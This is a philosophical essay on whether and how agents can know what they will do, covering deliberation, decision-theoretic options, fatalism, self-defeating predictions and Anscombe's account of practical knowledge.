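# Knowing what one will do: self-knowledge, deliberation and choice

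## Options, choices and knowledge of them

Self-knowledge of action is an agent's knowledge of what it is doing, what it intends and what it will do. Philosophers of action, decision theorists and game theorists study it, mostly in separate literatures. They ask whether an agent can know which of its options it will take before it has chosen, whether choosing is itself a way of coming to know, and whether knowing this beforehand would already settle the choice. They also ask what happens when an option becomes better or worse as the agent comes to expect to take it, and when the players in a game have common knowledge of their choices, meaning that all know them, all know that all know them, and so on.

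Suppose Nora is about to leave for work and can take either the train or the bus. Her flatmate, who has watched her leave for a year, expects her to take the train because it is raining and she nearly always takes the train in the rain. Nora has all of the flatmate's evidence, and she also knows that she slept badly and would like a seat. If knowing what someone will do were only a matter of having good evidence about them, Nora should be better placed than her flatmate to know which she will take. Yet when the flatmate asks, she naturally answers "I haven't decided yet", which sounds like an admission that she doesn't know. A minute later she decides on the train, and now she does seem to know, though she has learnt nothing new about her habits, the weather or the timetable.

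She could have given the flatmate's answer, that it would probably be the train, judging by her past choices. There is something odd about that answer, and *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a starker case. A friend comes into some money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track, though he agrees that saving it would be better. He says he is only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His forecast may be sound, but he is speculating about something that is his to decide.

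Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, separates two questions that the friend has run together. One is whether I will do something, and evidence bears on it. The other is whether to do it, and the reasons for and against doing it bear on that. A player who predicts that she will lose a match has looked at her opponent's form, while a player who decides to throw the match has looked at what she stands to gain by losing. Both expect to lose. Nora's flatmate can ask only whether Nora will take the train, but Nora can also ask whether to take it, and deciding that seems to answer the flatmate's question too. Evidence alone cannot settle whether to take it, because Nora can confidently predict her choice without having made it.

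### From facing a decision to acting

"Decision" can mean either the situation a person faces or what the person selects. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, separates the two with a convention worth keeping, on which one faces a decision and makes a choice. The one exception is "inner decision", a convenient name for the mental act of settling on something.

Nora faces a decision because she has more than one option. An option is something that an agent can bring about by choosing it now. Taking the train and taking the bus are both options for her, but making it the case that somebody found a cure for cancer two weeks ago is not (the example is from Hedden 2012, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*). The realized option is the one that the agent carries out. Before she chooses, Nora can ask what her options are and which of them she will realize. The second question causes trouble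 because she is still deliberating, that is, reasoning about what to do in order to make a choice. The weak thesis, on which a deliberating agent cannot be certain which of its current options it will or will not choose, applies only to this stage.

*Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) follows the philosopher Alfred Mele in treating a choice as a momentary act of forming an intention, separate from the deliberation that leads up to it. Before that moment, the agent intends to decide what to do but seldom intends to make a particular decision. Shepherd's example is the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot late in a 1987 final and decided not to take it. Until he decided, he had no definite idea what his decision would be. This raises the question of how an agent can apparently gain knowledge of what it will do by choosing, without gathering new evidence.

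A choice results in an intention. Haggard, Mele and colleagues, in *Free Will Lexicon*, describe someone who intends to do something as at least temporarily settled on doing it, and they distinguish intentions to act now from intentions to act later. If Nora decides on Sunday to take Friday's train, she has all week to wonder whether her resolve will hold. Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, take the strongest view, that intending to do something just is believing, on the basis of one's practical reasoning, that one will do it. The more common view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that no combination of desires and beliefs amounts to an intention.

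The last stage is the act. Nora walks to the station and boards, and if somebody rings to ask what she is doing, she can say without looking. This is practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of its own intentional action. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it does not come from observing the action. Not every action goes through all the stages. Haggard and colleagues give the example of unlocking one's own front door, which a person may intend and do without having chosen to. So people can't always know what they are doing by remembering what they chose.

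### Knowing, being certain and thinking it likely

To believe something is to take it to be true, but knowing it also requires that it be true. Hedden illustrates the difference with two hikers. Jane comes to a raging creek, believes that she can ford it, and can. Twin Jane has exactly the same beliefs and desires at another creek, but she can't ford it. If Jane's belief is well founded, she knows that she can ford her creek, whereas Twin Jane only believes it, and neither can tell by introspection which of the two she is.

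Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that obeys the rules of probability, so a credence of 0.7 in rain goes with one of 0.3 in no rain. Certainty is credence 1, which is much stronger than certainty in the everyday sense because it leaves no room for being wrong. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks whether it would really be rational to bet one's life on such certainties. Gallow lists, among unremarkable pieces of knowledge about the future, that he will make mapo tofu for dinner. Most people would agree that he knows this, but few would bet their lives on it. If they are right on both counts, one can know what one will do without being certain of it in this strict sense.

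Suppose that on Thursday evening Nora says one of three things about Friday: "I know I will take the train", "I am certain I will take the train", or "I think it is 70% likely that I will take the train". On Friday she takes the bus.

If she said that she knew, she was wrong, because there was no such fact to know. If she said that she was certain, she may have reported her state of mind correctly, even though what she was certain of was false. If she said 70%, her taking the bus does not show that she was mistaken about Friday, since she had left a credence of 0.3 for not taking the train. The difference matters for the whole discussion of deliberation. The weak thesis, for instance, applies to the second remark but not the third, so someone could accept it and still think that a person who is deliberating may put her own chances of taking the train at 70%.

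### Expected utility

Decision theory supplies the usual account of which option an agent ought to choose. As Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, sets it out, the agent considers each possible outcome of realizing an option, multiplies the utility of that outcome (a number for how much she wants it) by her credence that it would come about if she realized the option, and adds up the results. The sum is the option's expected utility, and she ought to choose an option for which it is greatest. In symbols, with Cr for credence and U for utility:

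EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of Cr(O, supposing A) × U(O)

Nora likes the train, but it is useless if the company has cancelled it. The bus is dull but always runs. Suppose her credence that the trains are running is 0.8, and her utilities are as follows.

| | Trains running (0.8) | Trains cancelled (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Bus | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The expected value of taking the train is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and that of taking the bus is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 = 7, so she ought to choose the train. If a rumour of a strike lowers her credence that the trains are running to 0.6, the expected value of taking the train falls to 6 and she ought to choose the bus.

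The 0.8 is Nora's credence about the railway. The table includes no option-credence, meaning her credence that she herself will realize one of the options she is choosing among, and she can do the calculation without one. Mullen notes that there are two views of what "supposing A" means. Evidential decision theory treats A as evidence, so an option scores well if learning that one had taken it would be good news. Causal decision theory considers what would happen if one were to do A. The difference matters in some decisions but not in Nora's, because her choice neither affects the railway nor tells her anything about it.

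### Outward acts or inner decisions

The label "Train" in the table is slightly inaccurate. If the company has cancelled the train, Nora can't take it, so the row really stands for something like going to the station. If we read "takes the train" strictly, then supposing that she takes it means supposing that the trains are running. On that supposition, her credence that they are running is 1 and the expected utility is 10, so taking the train would come out better than taking the bus however strong the rumours of a strike.

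In Schwarz's example, you come across a shrub and wonder whether to eat one of its berries. They are blueberries, but for all you know they are poisonous tutsan berries. You can eat a blueberry, in the sense that you could make a decision that would result in your eating one. But if eating a blueberry counted as one of your options, you would evaluate it without considering the risk of poisoning, since blueberries don't cause tutsan poisoning. An option therefore has to be an act under a description that doesn't assume anything the agent is unsure of. One condition Schwarz considers for securing this makes self-knowledge part of the definition, so that something is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision. If you have a blueberry and a tutsan berry in front of you and don't know which is which, you may be sure that you can eat the blueberry,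 but you can't become sure that you are about to eat it merely by deciding.

Hardly any outward act passes that test. Schwarz is fairly sure of being able to raise an arm, but muscles can fail. A natural response is to look for options among inner acts instead. A strike can stop Nora from taking the train, but it apparently can't stop her from deciding to take it. Hedden argues along these lines that a person's options are always decisions. On this account, an option must be something the agent can do and believes it can do, and agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Fording the creek therefore doesn't count as an option for Jane, since she can do it but her twin, who has the same beliefs and desires, can't. Both women can decide to ford it, so that decision seems to meet the conditions.

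The world can also prevent a decision. *Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) imagines a duplicate of the agent, alike in every inner respect, who is about to be hit by a bus. She has no time to do anything, even decide, so she has no options. If agents with the same minds must have the same options, then the original agent has none either, and by the same reasoning nobody ever has any. Koon drops the requirement that duplicates have the same options and counts simple bodily movements as options, adding that people often know better which movements they can make than which decisions they can make. The argument seems to show that inner decisions have no special guarantee of being available. It doesn't show that they are never the better choice of option, and they plainly are where a strike is likely.

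Schwarz also questions why a person should be absolutely certain of what she has just decided, or certain that she has decided anything. And an expert marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle, for which he has no thoughts of the form "I decide to do this one". Schwarz's own proposal starts from a robot whose control system sends a command that normally moves it to the left, though the floor may be slippery. Its designers can give it an internal tag for that command and let it learn how likely a leftward movement is, given the tag. When it chooses, it becomes certain of the tag and, say, 80% confident of moving left. Schwarz suggests modelling people in the same way. This keeps the idea that choosing brings certainty, but the agent becomes certain only of something that describes nothing, not even the decision. Anything she could put into words about what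 she is going to do remains merely probable.

*Options as mentalia* (2026) instead proposes that options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves. Someone choosing where to have dinner chooses only among the restaurants she has heard of, and a painter wondering what to paint isn't picking from a stock of things that already exist. This is a good account of what goes through a person's mind, but it is too broad for present purposes. If Nora wrongly thinks a train is running, taking it would count as one of her options even though she can't take it.

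In practice, the dispute seldom changes what anyone should choose. Schwarz allows that describing options as ordinary acts does little harm when failure is a remote possibility, and that they can be described as decisions or intentions when failure is more likely. Nora's options are normally taking the train and taking the bus, but during a strike they are setting out for the station and setting out for the bus stop. She may then know which of these she will do but have little idea how she will get to work.

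## Whether knowing an action settles that it will happen

Suppose Nora knows on Thursday evening that she will take Friday's train. Since knowledge requires truth, it follows that she will take it. Her knowledge settles the matter in the same sense that knowledge of the past does. If someone knows that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, it follows that he crossed it, but their knowledge did not cause him to cross. Similarly, we cannot infer from Nora's knowledge why she takes the train or whether she could have taken the bus.

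Expecting to take the train can also help cause her to take it. Because she expects to, she doesn't look up the bus times and she tells a colleague which train to meet, so by eight o'clock the bus would be a nuisance. Like most causes, her expectation can fail to have its effect. It needn't be knowledge, since a groundless belief would have kept her from looking up the bus times just as well. Someone can know what she will do without influencing it. If her flatmate knows that she will take the train and keeps quiet about it, it follows that she will take it, but the flatmate's knowledge doesn't cause her to. Some philosophers make a much stronger causal claim, that a decision is a belief that makes itself true.

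Game theorists sometimes assume that in every state of a model (a full description of what the players do and know) where a player does A, she knows that she does A. This assumption goes from the act to the knowledge, but showing that knowledge forces the act would require the reverse. The same model will normally also have states in which she does B and knows that she does B.

### "I know I will, so I can't do otherwise"

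A fatalist holds that nobody can ever do anything except what they in fact do. Here is how a fatalist might argue from Nora's knowledge:

1. Nora knows that she will take the train.
2. Necessarily, if Nora knows that she will take the train, she will take it.
3. So, necessarily, she will take the train.
4. If it is necessary that she will take the train, she can't do otherwise.
5. So she can't do otherwise.

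The third line doesn't follow from the first two. We therefore don't need to reject the first premise by denying that people ever know what they will do, which would be a lot to give up. The fourth premise is hard to dispute. The second is just that knowledge entails truth. It rules out Nora's knowing that she will take the train and then not taking it, but she could still take the bus, provided that in that case she didn't know she would take the train. Similarly, it is necessary that if Ana won the race, she ran in it, but it doesn't follow from the fact that she won that she had to run.

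In symbols, the fatalist's premises are □(K → T) and K, where K stands for "Nora knows that she will take the train", T for "she will take it" and □ for "necessarily". T follows from these premises, but □T doesn't, because deriving it would require □K.

A fatalist can't claim □K, because it isn't a necessary truth that Nora knows anything about trains. But the fatalist can claim something close to it. On Friday, Nora has no power over whether she knew on Thursday, because that is now in the past and nobody can change the past. The argument is valid if the fatalist adds a second premise, that if Nora has no power over one fact, she has no power over any fact it necessitates.

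The weak step is the claim that Nora has no power over whether she knew. She can't change the confidence and evidence she had on Thursday, but whether they amounted to knowledge depends partly on what she does on Friday, much as whether somebody backed the winner on Thursday depends on Friday's race. If she took the bus, she would have been confident but wrong on Thursday, so there would have been no knowledge to destroy. The fatalist who says that she can't affect whether she knew is therefore already assuming that she can't take the bus. The fatalist could appeal instead to her state of mind on Thursday, which is beyond her power, but that doesn't entail that she takes the train.

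A fatalist could reply that the whole physical state of the world on Thursday, together with the laws of nature, does entail what she will do. That is determinism, which may or may not threaten her freedom, but the argument no longer depends on her knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* makes the same point about prediction. People are alarmed by the thought that the distant past physically necessitates their present movements, and that thought would be no less alarming if no demon or god predicted those movements.

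### Telling the agent what she will do

So far the flatmate has not told Nora the forecast. Once the flatmate says "you'll take the train", the forecast is one more thing for Nora to react to, and it may no longer be correct.

Let p be the probability that the flatmate announces, and let f(p) be the chance that Nora takes the train after hearing it. Suppose Nora slightly dislikes being predictable, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If she hears that there is no chance of her taking the train, the chance is 0.9. If she hears that she is certain to take it, the chance falls to 0.3. The flatmate could try to correct for this. Announcing 0.9 would make the true chance 0.36, announcing 0.36 would make it 0.684, and announcing 0.684 would make it about 0.49. Each correction spoils itself, but by less each time, and the figures close in on the value that satisfies

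p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625.

This is a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after the agent takes it into account. The flatmate can say "56.25%" aloud and be right, though Nora may still go either way.

Suppose someone does A exactly when p, the announced probability that he will do A, is below 0.5. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, calls him Bob and describes a machine that is 99% accurate about what he will do when he hasn't seen its prediction. Researchers then show him the prediction. If it is below 0.5, he is certain to do A, so the only correct figure would have been 1. If it is 0.5 or more, he is certain not to do A, so the only correct figure would have been 0. Bob therefore has no fixed point, because no figure shown to him can be correct. Someone who does A exactly when the announced figure is 0.5 or more has two fixed points, 0 and 1.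 A forecaster who announces either one to him will be right, but has no evidence for choosing between them until one is announced.

Askell argues that three assumptions can't all be true: that some process predicts every process accurately, that some process always does the opposite of what it receives as a prediction, and that someone can connect the two. Rejecting the third would mean supposing that the machine breaks down or prints nonsense every time the researchers try the experiment, which Askell finds unsatisfactory. It seems better to accept that in some situations no announced prediction would be accurate. This is a small concession, since an announced prediction helps cause the action it is about. The machine can still be right about Bob if the researchers keep its prediction from him in a sealed envelope.

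### Forecasts that a whole electorate reads

Pollsters have a version of the same worry, because publishing a forecast can change the result. Some voters may flock to the leader and others may rally to the underdog. In 1954 the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued that a pollster could in principle publish a forecast that comes true even after voters react to it. His proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. When the forecast is a single vote share, the actual share can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So if the actual share changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

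Simon's argument depends on the result varying continuously with the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. Nora's line meets this condition, but Bob's doesn't, because his chance of doing A jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5. The argument also shows only that an accurate forecast exists. To find it, the pollsters would have to know how voters would react to forecasts that nobody has published.

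The cosmologist John Barrow, in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete things like choices. For one person facing a yes-or-no choice and a yes-or-no prediction, this is plainly right. The objection matters less for an electorate. Votes come in whole numbers, so an exactly correct forecast may not exist. But if changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than 50 votes, then by the same reasoning as before, some forecast will be within 50 votes of the result, which is accurate enough for polling. The serious exception is a threshold that many people respond to at once. If thousands of supporters stay at home as soon as the forecast puts their candidate above 50%, there may be no forecast close to the result, much as there was no correct prediction for Bob.

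### Porridge, prunes and the book of life

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the brain scientist Donald MacKay argues that a prediction of your choice may fail if you are shown it. He imagines that you are about to choose between porridge and prunes for breakfast, and that a super-observer knows every detail of your brain and everything that could influence it. If your brain is a deterministic system, the observer can predict your choice, but can't be sure the prediction will hold once you read it, because reading it would change the brain state it was based on. Trying to allow for that effect in advance leads to an endless regress, since the allowance changes the prediction and so changes the effect of reading it. By contrast, once a sneeze is far enough along, you can read that you are about to sneeze and be unable to stop it. MacKay proposes this difference as the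 test of whether an act is voluntary.

MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, puts the claim in terms of "unconditional assent", which people are logically committed to give a claim once they accept the theory and data behind it. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data, for example, has to accept their date for the next eclipse. MacKay holds that no prediction of your choice requires your unconditional assent before you choose, though it may well require everyone else's. An onlooker who disbelieved the secret prediction that you will choose porridge would be mistaken. But if you came to disbelieve it, you would no longer be in the state the observer relied on, so the prediction might no longer be right.

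This is a good argument for "might not" but a poor one for "can't". The regress can converge, as it did for Nora, and a change in your brain need not change what you eat for breakfast. Somebody who loves porridge and hates prunes will have porridge whether the observer predicts porridge, predicts prunes or says nothing. The observer can work this out and announce it, and the porridge lover would be wrong to disbelieve it. Yet eating porridge because you love it is clearly voluntary, so MacKay's test gives the wrong answer here and the general claim is false. But where a choice is sensitive to the prediction, an onlooker's evidence may not carry over to the chooser.

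The philosopher Alvin Goldman attacked the general claim in a different way in 1968, with a story that Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reproduces. Goldman finds an old book in the library with his own name as its title. It describes his childhood correctly, and the entry for the present minute describes him reading it. He decides to prove the book wrong. He turns to an entry 18 minutes ahead, which reads "He is reading this sentence", and shuts the book so that he won't be reading that sentence at that time. Then he goes back to an earlier passage, which seems safe, and becomes absorbed in a memory. When his attention returns, it is 3:21. He thinks the entry was for 3:19, so he must have succeeded. He opens the book to make sure, skips a couple of pages, and sees "He is reading this sentence" under 3:21.

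Goldman concludes only that our world may be determined, since a determined world in which someone reads correct predictions of his own acts could look very much like ours. His story does seem coherent, which is enough to refute anyone who thinks that no reader could have such a book. But the book succeeds only because Goldman gets the time wrong. Every entry he reads in advance must still come true after he has read it, and nothing guarantees that such an entry can always be written. Broadview Press' textbook *Free Will* (2011) describes a reader, Fred Schmidlap, for whom it can't. Fred owns pink socks and green socks, reads his book of life in advance and wears whichever pair it doesn't mention, so no book he reads can be right about his socks.

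The textbook asks whether this gives Fred free will. That seems doubtful, because a very simple machine can do the same.

### A predictor who is part of what it predicts

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Ismael asks what would happen if a being who knew the whole state of a deterministic world had to tell the box its prediction. The being should be able to work out what the box will do, yet any prediction it gives the box will be wrong.

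Part of Ismael's answer is that determinism doesn't imply that anyone inside the world could be such a being. In Newton's physics, no list of past events settles what happens next unless we add that the list is complete, since something left off it could always interfere. Nobody inside the world can establish that a list is complete by collecting more facts. In special relativity, influences that couldn't have reached us a moment ago keep arriving, so what has affected us up to now never settles what happens even slightly later.

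The other part bears more directly on deliberation. The box's behaviour depends on the prediction, so the predictor has to predict its own prediction, and as soon as it does, it has a reason to change that prediction. More knowledge of the past doesn't help, because the past affects the flash of light only through the prediction. More computing power doesn't help either. The physicist Seth Lloyd argued that people can't foresee their decisions because there is generally no quicker way to find out what they will decide than to deliberate or do something equally complex. Ismael uses the box to object that even if there were a quicker way, people could look at the answer and do something else.

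Interference can also work in the predictor's favour. If we ask a computer "what answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks that "what will I decide?" is the same kind of question for the person deciding. Nora can't get it wrong by deciding one way rather than the other, so her evidence doesn't limit what she may decide. Once she has decided, she can use her decision as new evidence to predict the rest of her day. How good this evidence is depends on how well her decisions control what follows. A decision to raise a hand in the next second is very good evidence that the hand will go up, while a decision about how much to exercise this month is weaker evidence, because people's resolve fails.

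That account helps explain why the flatmate's evidence matters so little to Nora after she has decided. The rain and her habits bear on whether she takes the train mainly through her decision, and she now has the decision itself. But Ismael's claim that people can't have stable beliefs about their own future until they have chosen seems too strong. If Nora reacted to her own estimates the way she reacts to the flatmate's, she could settle on 0.5625 and remain undecided. If she were instead like the obliging person, expecting the train and expecting the bus would both turn out correct, so she couldn't choose between them by asking which was true. Interference gives her a reason not to be certain in advance, but it doesn't show that she can't have an estimate.

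### Asking people to predict themselves

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published three experiments on how much people respond to their own predictions. In each, some people predicted whether they would agree to a request and later received that request. A control group received the request without having predicted anything. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) gives the figures.

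| Request | People in the study | Control group who agreed | Prediction group who said they would agree | Prediction group who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |

People predicted that they would be much less willing to write the essay or sing, and far more willing to collect for charity, than the control groups were. Compared with what the same people went on to do, the first two predictions were nearly perfect and the third was off by 17 percentage points instead of 44. Sherman called these errors of prediction "self-erasing". However, the percentages describe groups, so although 44% expected to sing and 42% sang, the people who sang weren't necessarily the ones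 who had expected to.

It also isn't obvious that the predictions themselves changed what people did. People asked to predict whether they would collect for charity had to think about doing so, which the control group had no reason to do. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) report Sherman's own suggestion that predicting an act leads people to imagine performing it and to connect it with reasons for doing it. Spangenberg and Greenwald suggest that predicting makes people notice a gap between their principles and their behaviour, which they then close. On both accounts, something more than the expectation leads people to act.

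The night before the 1984 American presidential election, Greenwald and colleagues asked some students to predict whether they would vote, and all of them said they would. Among the 56 students whose turnout the researchers could confirm, 87% of the prediction group voted, compared with 62% of the others. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be statistically significant.

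Psychologists now usually call this the question-behaviour effect. When Spangenberg and Greenwald combined the 11 tests they could find, the average correlation between making a prediction and acting accordingly was 0.13, which is small. Leaving out two large studies that had found no effect raised it to 0.205, but excluding unsuccessful studies will always raise an average. Even the 0.13 is somewhat high, because they weighted each study by the square root of its size. Weighting by the number of participants, which gives large studies their full influence, lowers it to about 0.07.

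In one of the two failures, a study of 1,139 voters in a closely fought Senate race, 87% of those who made no prediction voted anyway, which left little room for predictions to raise turnout. In the other, a university asked its alumni to predict whether they would pledge a donation, and 46% pledged, the same percentage as in the control group. The researchers found signs that the alumni saw the question as an attempt to manipulate them, and suggested that resentment had cancelled out the usual effect. If so, the alumni reacted a little like Bob, though not strongly enough to do the opposite.

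## Anscombe's account of knowing what one is doing

In Sherman's experiments the prediction came before the act, so either could happen without the other. A person's knowledge of what she is doing now seems harder to separate from her doing it. If Nora were walking to the station without knowing it, we would wonder whether she was going there on purpose. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) bases her account of intentional action on this connection. She holds that someone who does something intentionally knows without observation that she is doing it, and that her knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

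### One action under many descriptions

Anscombe identifies intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that". For example, a man might lean on a bell push while he talks, without realizing that he is ringing the bell. If so, he isn't ringing it intentionally. Knowing what one is doing is therefore part of what makes an action intentional.

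The man may still have been leaning on the wall on purpose, and his leaning there was the same action as his ringing the bell. So an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe's main example is a man working a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, and replenishing the water supply of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him about it, so he is also poisoning the people in the house, who run a murderous state. His arm also casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. All these descriptions are true of him, but he may know nothing about the shadow.

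If we ask the man why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he says he is filling the tank, and so on. Each answer gives a wider description under which he is acting intentionally, but the series eventually ends. The man hopes that good people will take power and bring about something like heaven on earth, but Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, places that hope outside the action because the man has no working idea of how the action would bring about what he hopes for.

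Knowing that one is doing something isn't enough to make it intentional. Suppose the man knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job, which is to pump. He knows that he is poisoning the household, yet he may not be doing that intentionally. Anscombe suggests telling him that the poison is old and won't work, to see how he reacts. If he was trying to kill them, he will probably be annoyed or go looking for fresh poison. If he was only doing his job, he will go on pumping. So if knowledge distinguishes what people do intentionally from what they merely foresee, it has to be a special kind of knowledge.

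### Knowing without looking

Anscombe introduces knowledge without observation using the example of the position of one's limbs. People normally know whether their knee is bent without working it out from a tingle they feel only when it is bent. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the idea to the late notes of Anscombe's teacher, Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom knowing how one's finger is moving amounts to being able to say how it is moving. Anscombe adds that this counts as knowledge because people can get it wrong. She doesn't say the same about where one feels a pain, because a person can't think she knows where it is and be mistaken.

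It is much less obvious that anyone could know without observation that she is painting a wall yellow. Anscombe rejects the tempting answer that the painter knows only her intention in this way and finds out about the wall by looking. Opening a window consists in making certain movements with a certain result, so knowing that one is opening it includes knowing that the result is coming about. In Anscombe's words, "I do what happens". If the action included only what the agent could be sure of without observation, she would merely be watching the window open.

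Anscombe's model is a man who directs the building of a house by giving orders, without seeing it or getting reports. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, treats this example as Anscombe's definition of practical knowledge. The obvious objection is that the man knows only what the house is like *if* the workers have obeyed him. Anscombe replies with a case in which she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She asks whether she should say "this is what I am writing, if my intention is getting executed" or just "this is what I am writing".

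The second answer is plainly the natural one, but the blackboard is an easy case because chalk seldom fails. The builder's case is harder. If he has heard nothing for six months and says that the roof is on, he is relying on his workers, and any good reason he has to rely on them presumably comes from having seen them or others at work.

The philosopher Hanna Pickard has proposed that people know what they are doing by feeling their bodies move from the inside. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, objects that this feedback comes too late, because it takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain. That objection seems weak, since a delay of a twentieth of a second wouldn't undermine anyone's claim to know what she is doing. Newstead's better objection is that feedback from the muscles is about the body, whereas people know their actions under much broader descriptions.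 Someone raising her arm to vote knows that she is voting without knowing which muscles she is using.

Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, thinks Anscombe was right about the special role of this knowledge but wrong to say that it never rests on perception. Suppose the man at the pump has heard that the pipe often breaks, and he has a gauge that shows how much poisoned water is in the tank. He sees the level rising and so knows that he is filling the tank. Anscombe would say that he has two kinds of knowledge, one of what he is doing and one of what is happening to the water. But he can't know that he is filling the tank unless he knows that water is getting into it, and for that he needs the gauge. This seems right, and it means that people can know without observation that they are doing things like walking and writing, but not everything they do.

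### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe separates practical knowledge from speculative knowledge, the ordinary kind, which a person gets from the thing she knows about. She uses the difference between two lists to do this. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be the same word for word. If the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter" and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

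The example shows which of the two needs correcting, but it doesn't show that the shopper knows anything. A shopping list is more like an order than a statement, and "butter" on a list is neither true nor false. But as the shopper drops the margarine into his basket, he thinks he is buying butter, and that thought is false. Anscombe has a closer case, in which someone says to herself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Borrowing a phrase from the ancient philosopher Theophrastus, she says that the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgment. The pressing is what needs correcting, but the person has still said something false.

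Anscombe seems to go further when she writes, after describing the blackboard, that her knowledge would have been the same even if the chalk had failed and no words had appeared. Several commentators read this as her own view. Özaltun argues that the sentence belongs to an imaginary objector, because Anscombe immediately makes fun of a "funny sort of knowledge" of something that isn't so. Whoever is speaking, the claim can't be right if knowledge requires truth. Özaltun also makes the more useful point that a person can fail to know what she is doing because she performed badly, even if she misjudged no evidence.

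Anscombe also holds that when the man at the pump says he is replenishing the water supply, "there's a hole in the pipe" doesn't contradict his intention, but "Oh no, you aren't", said by someone who is about to stop him, does. Millgram explains that a man who learns of the hole can mend it or carry the water up in a bucket, so he can still intend to replenish the supply even though what he said was false.

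Schwenkler finds a causal difference behind the two lists. If the shopper notices that he has picked up margarine, he will normally put it back and look for butter. Someone who picks up a packet just to see what it is will only change his mind about what he is holding. The shopper uses what he knows about his action to guide it. The same difference separates the two men at the pump, since only the would-be killer will change what he does to make sure the poisoning succeeds.

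### What kind of cause

Anscombe takes the phrase "the cause of what it understands" from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who was writing about God. On Aquinas's view, the world contains what it does because God knows it, and God doesn't find out what it contains by examining it. To apply this to people, we need the distinction between efficient and formal causes, which Aquinas inherited from Aristotle. An efficient cause brings something about, as the blow of an axe brings down a tree. A formal cause makes something the kind of thing it is, as the arrangement of some chalk marks makes them a word.

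Many recent readers take Anscombe to mean a formal cause. In Schwenkler's example, Vashti is cracking an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Someone starting an omelette could make exactly the same movements. Vashti's understanding of what she is doing makes cracking the egg a step in making a soufflé, and without that understanding she wouldn't be making one. Newstead defends a reading of this kind, on which an action is intentional only under descriptions that the agent accepts. Millgram does too, and argues that an intention is the order of the steps within an action, not a mental state added to it. On this view, a person knows what she is doing because she gives the steps their order.

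In *Anscombe on Practical Knowledge* (2016), Kieran Setiya accepts the formal reading but limits it. He argues that Anscombe counts practical knowledge as the cause of what it understands only when its object is "formally the description of an executed intention". Signing a petition seems to meet this condition, whereas people can slide down a bank intentionally or not.

Newstead sets out a version of the more familiar efficient reading, but rejects it as an account of Anscombe. In this version, an agent can know what she is going to do because she is aware of her intention, and such intentions reliably cause such actions in the circumstances. This may well be a good explanation of how people know. But the intention causes the action, and the knowledge itself doesn't cause anything, so this can't be what Anscombe's phrase means.

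Schwenkler argues that she meant both kinds of cause, and he explicitly attributes both to her in *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on sections 44 to 48 of her book. He wants more than a formal cause because of Wittgenstein's story about leaves that say "Now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them about. Suppose the leaves are always right, and even think of each turn as a means to getting somewhere. Their thoughts give their movements an order of means and ends, but they aren't doing anything, because they have no influence over where they go. Whatever Anscombe meant, a true account of action must include some such influence, since without it people would be like the leaves.

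Whether self-knowledge determines what someone does depends on which of these causes it is. If it is a formal cause, it determines *which* action she is performing. When Vashti is cracking eggs, her understanding makes it the case that she is making a soufflé, but it doesn't determine that she will crack any eggs. Since it comes with the action, it can't rule out beforehand that she will make toast. Millgram even finds freedom here, because there are usually many ways to order one's steps towards an end, and which to take is up to the agent in a way that the facts are not.

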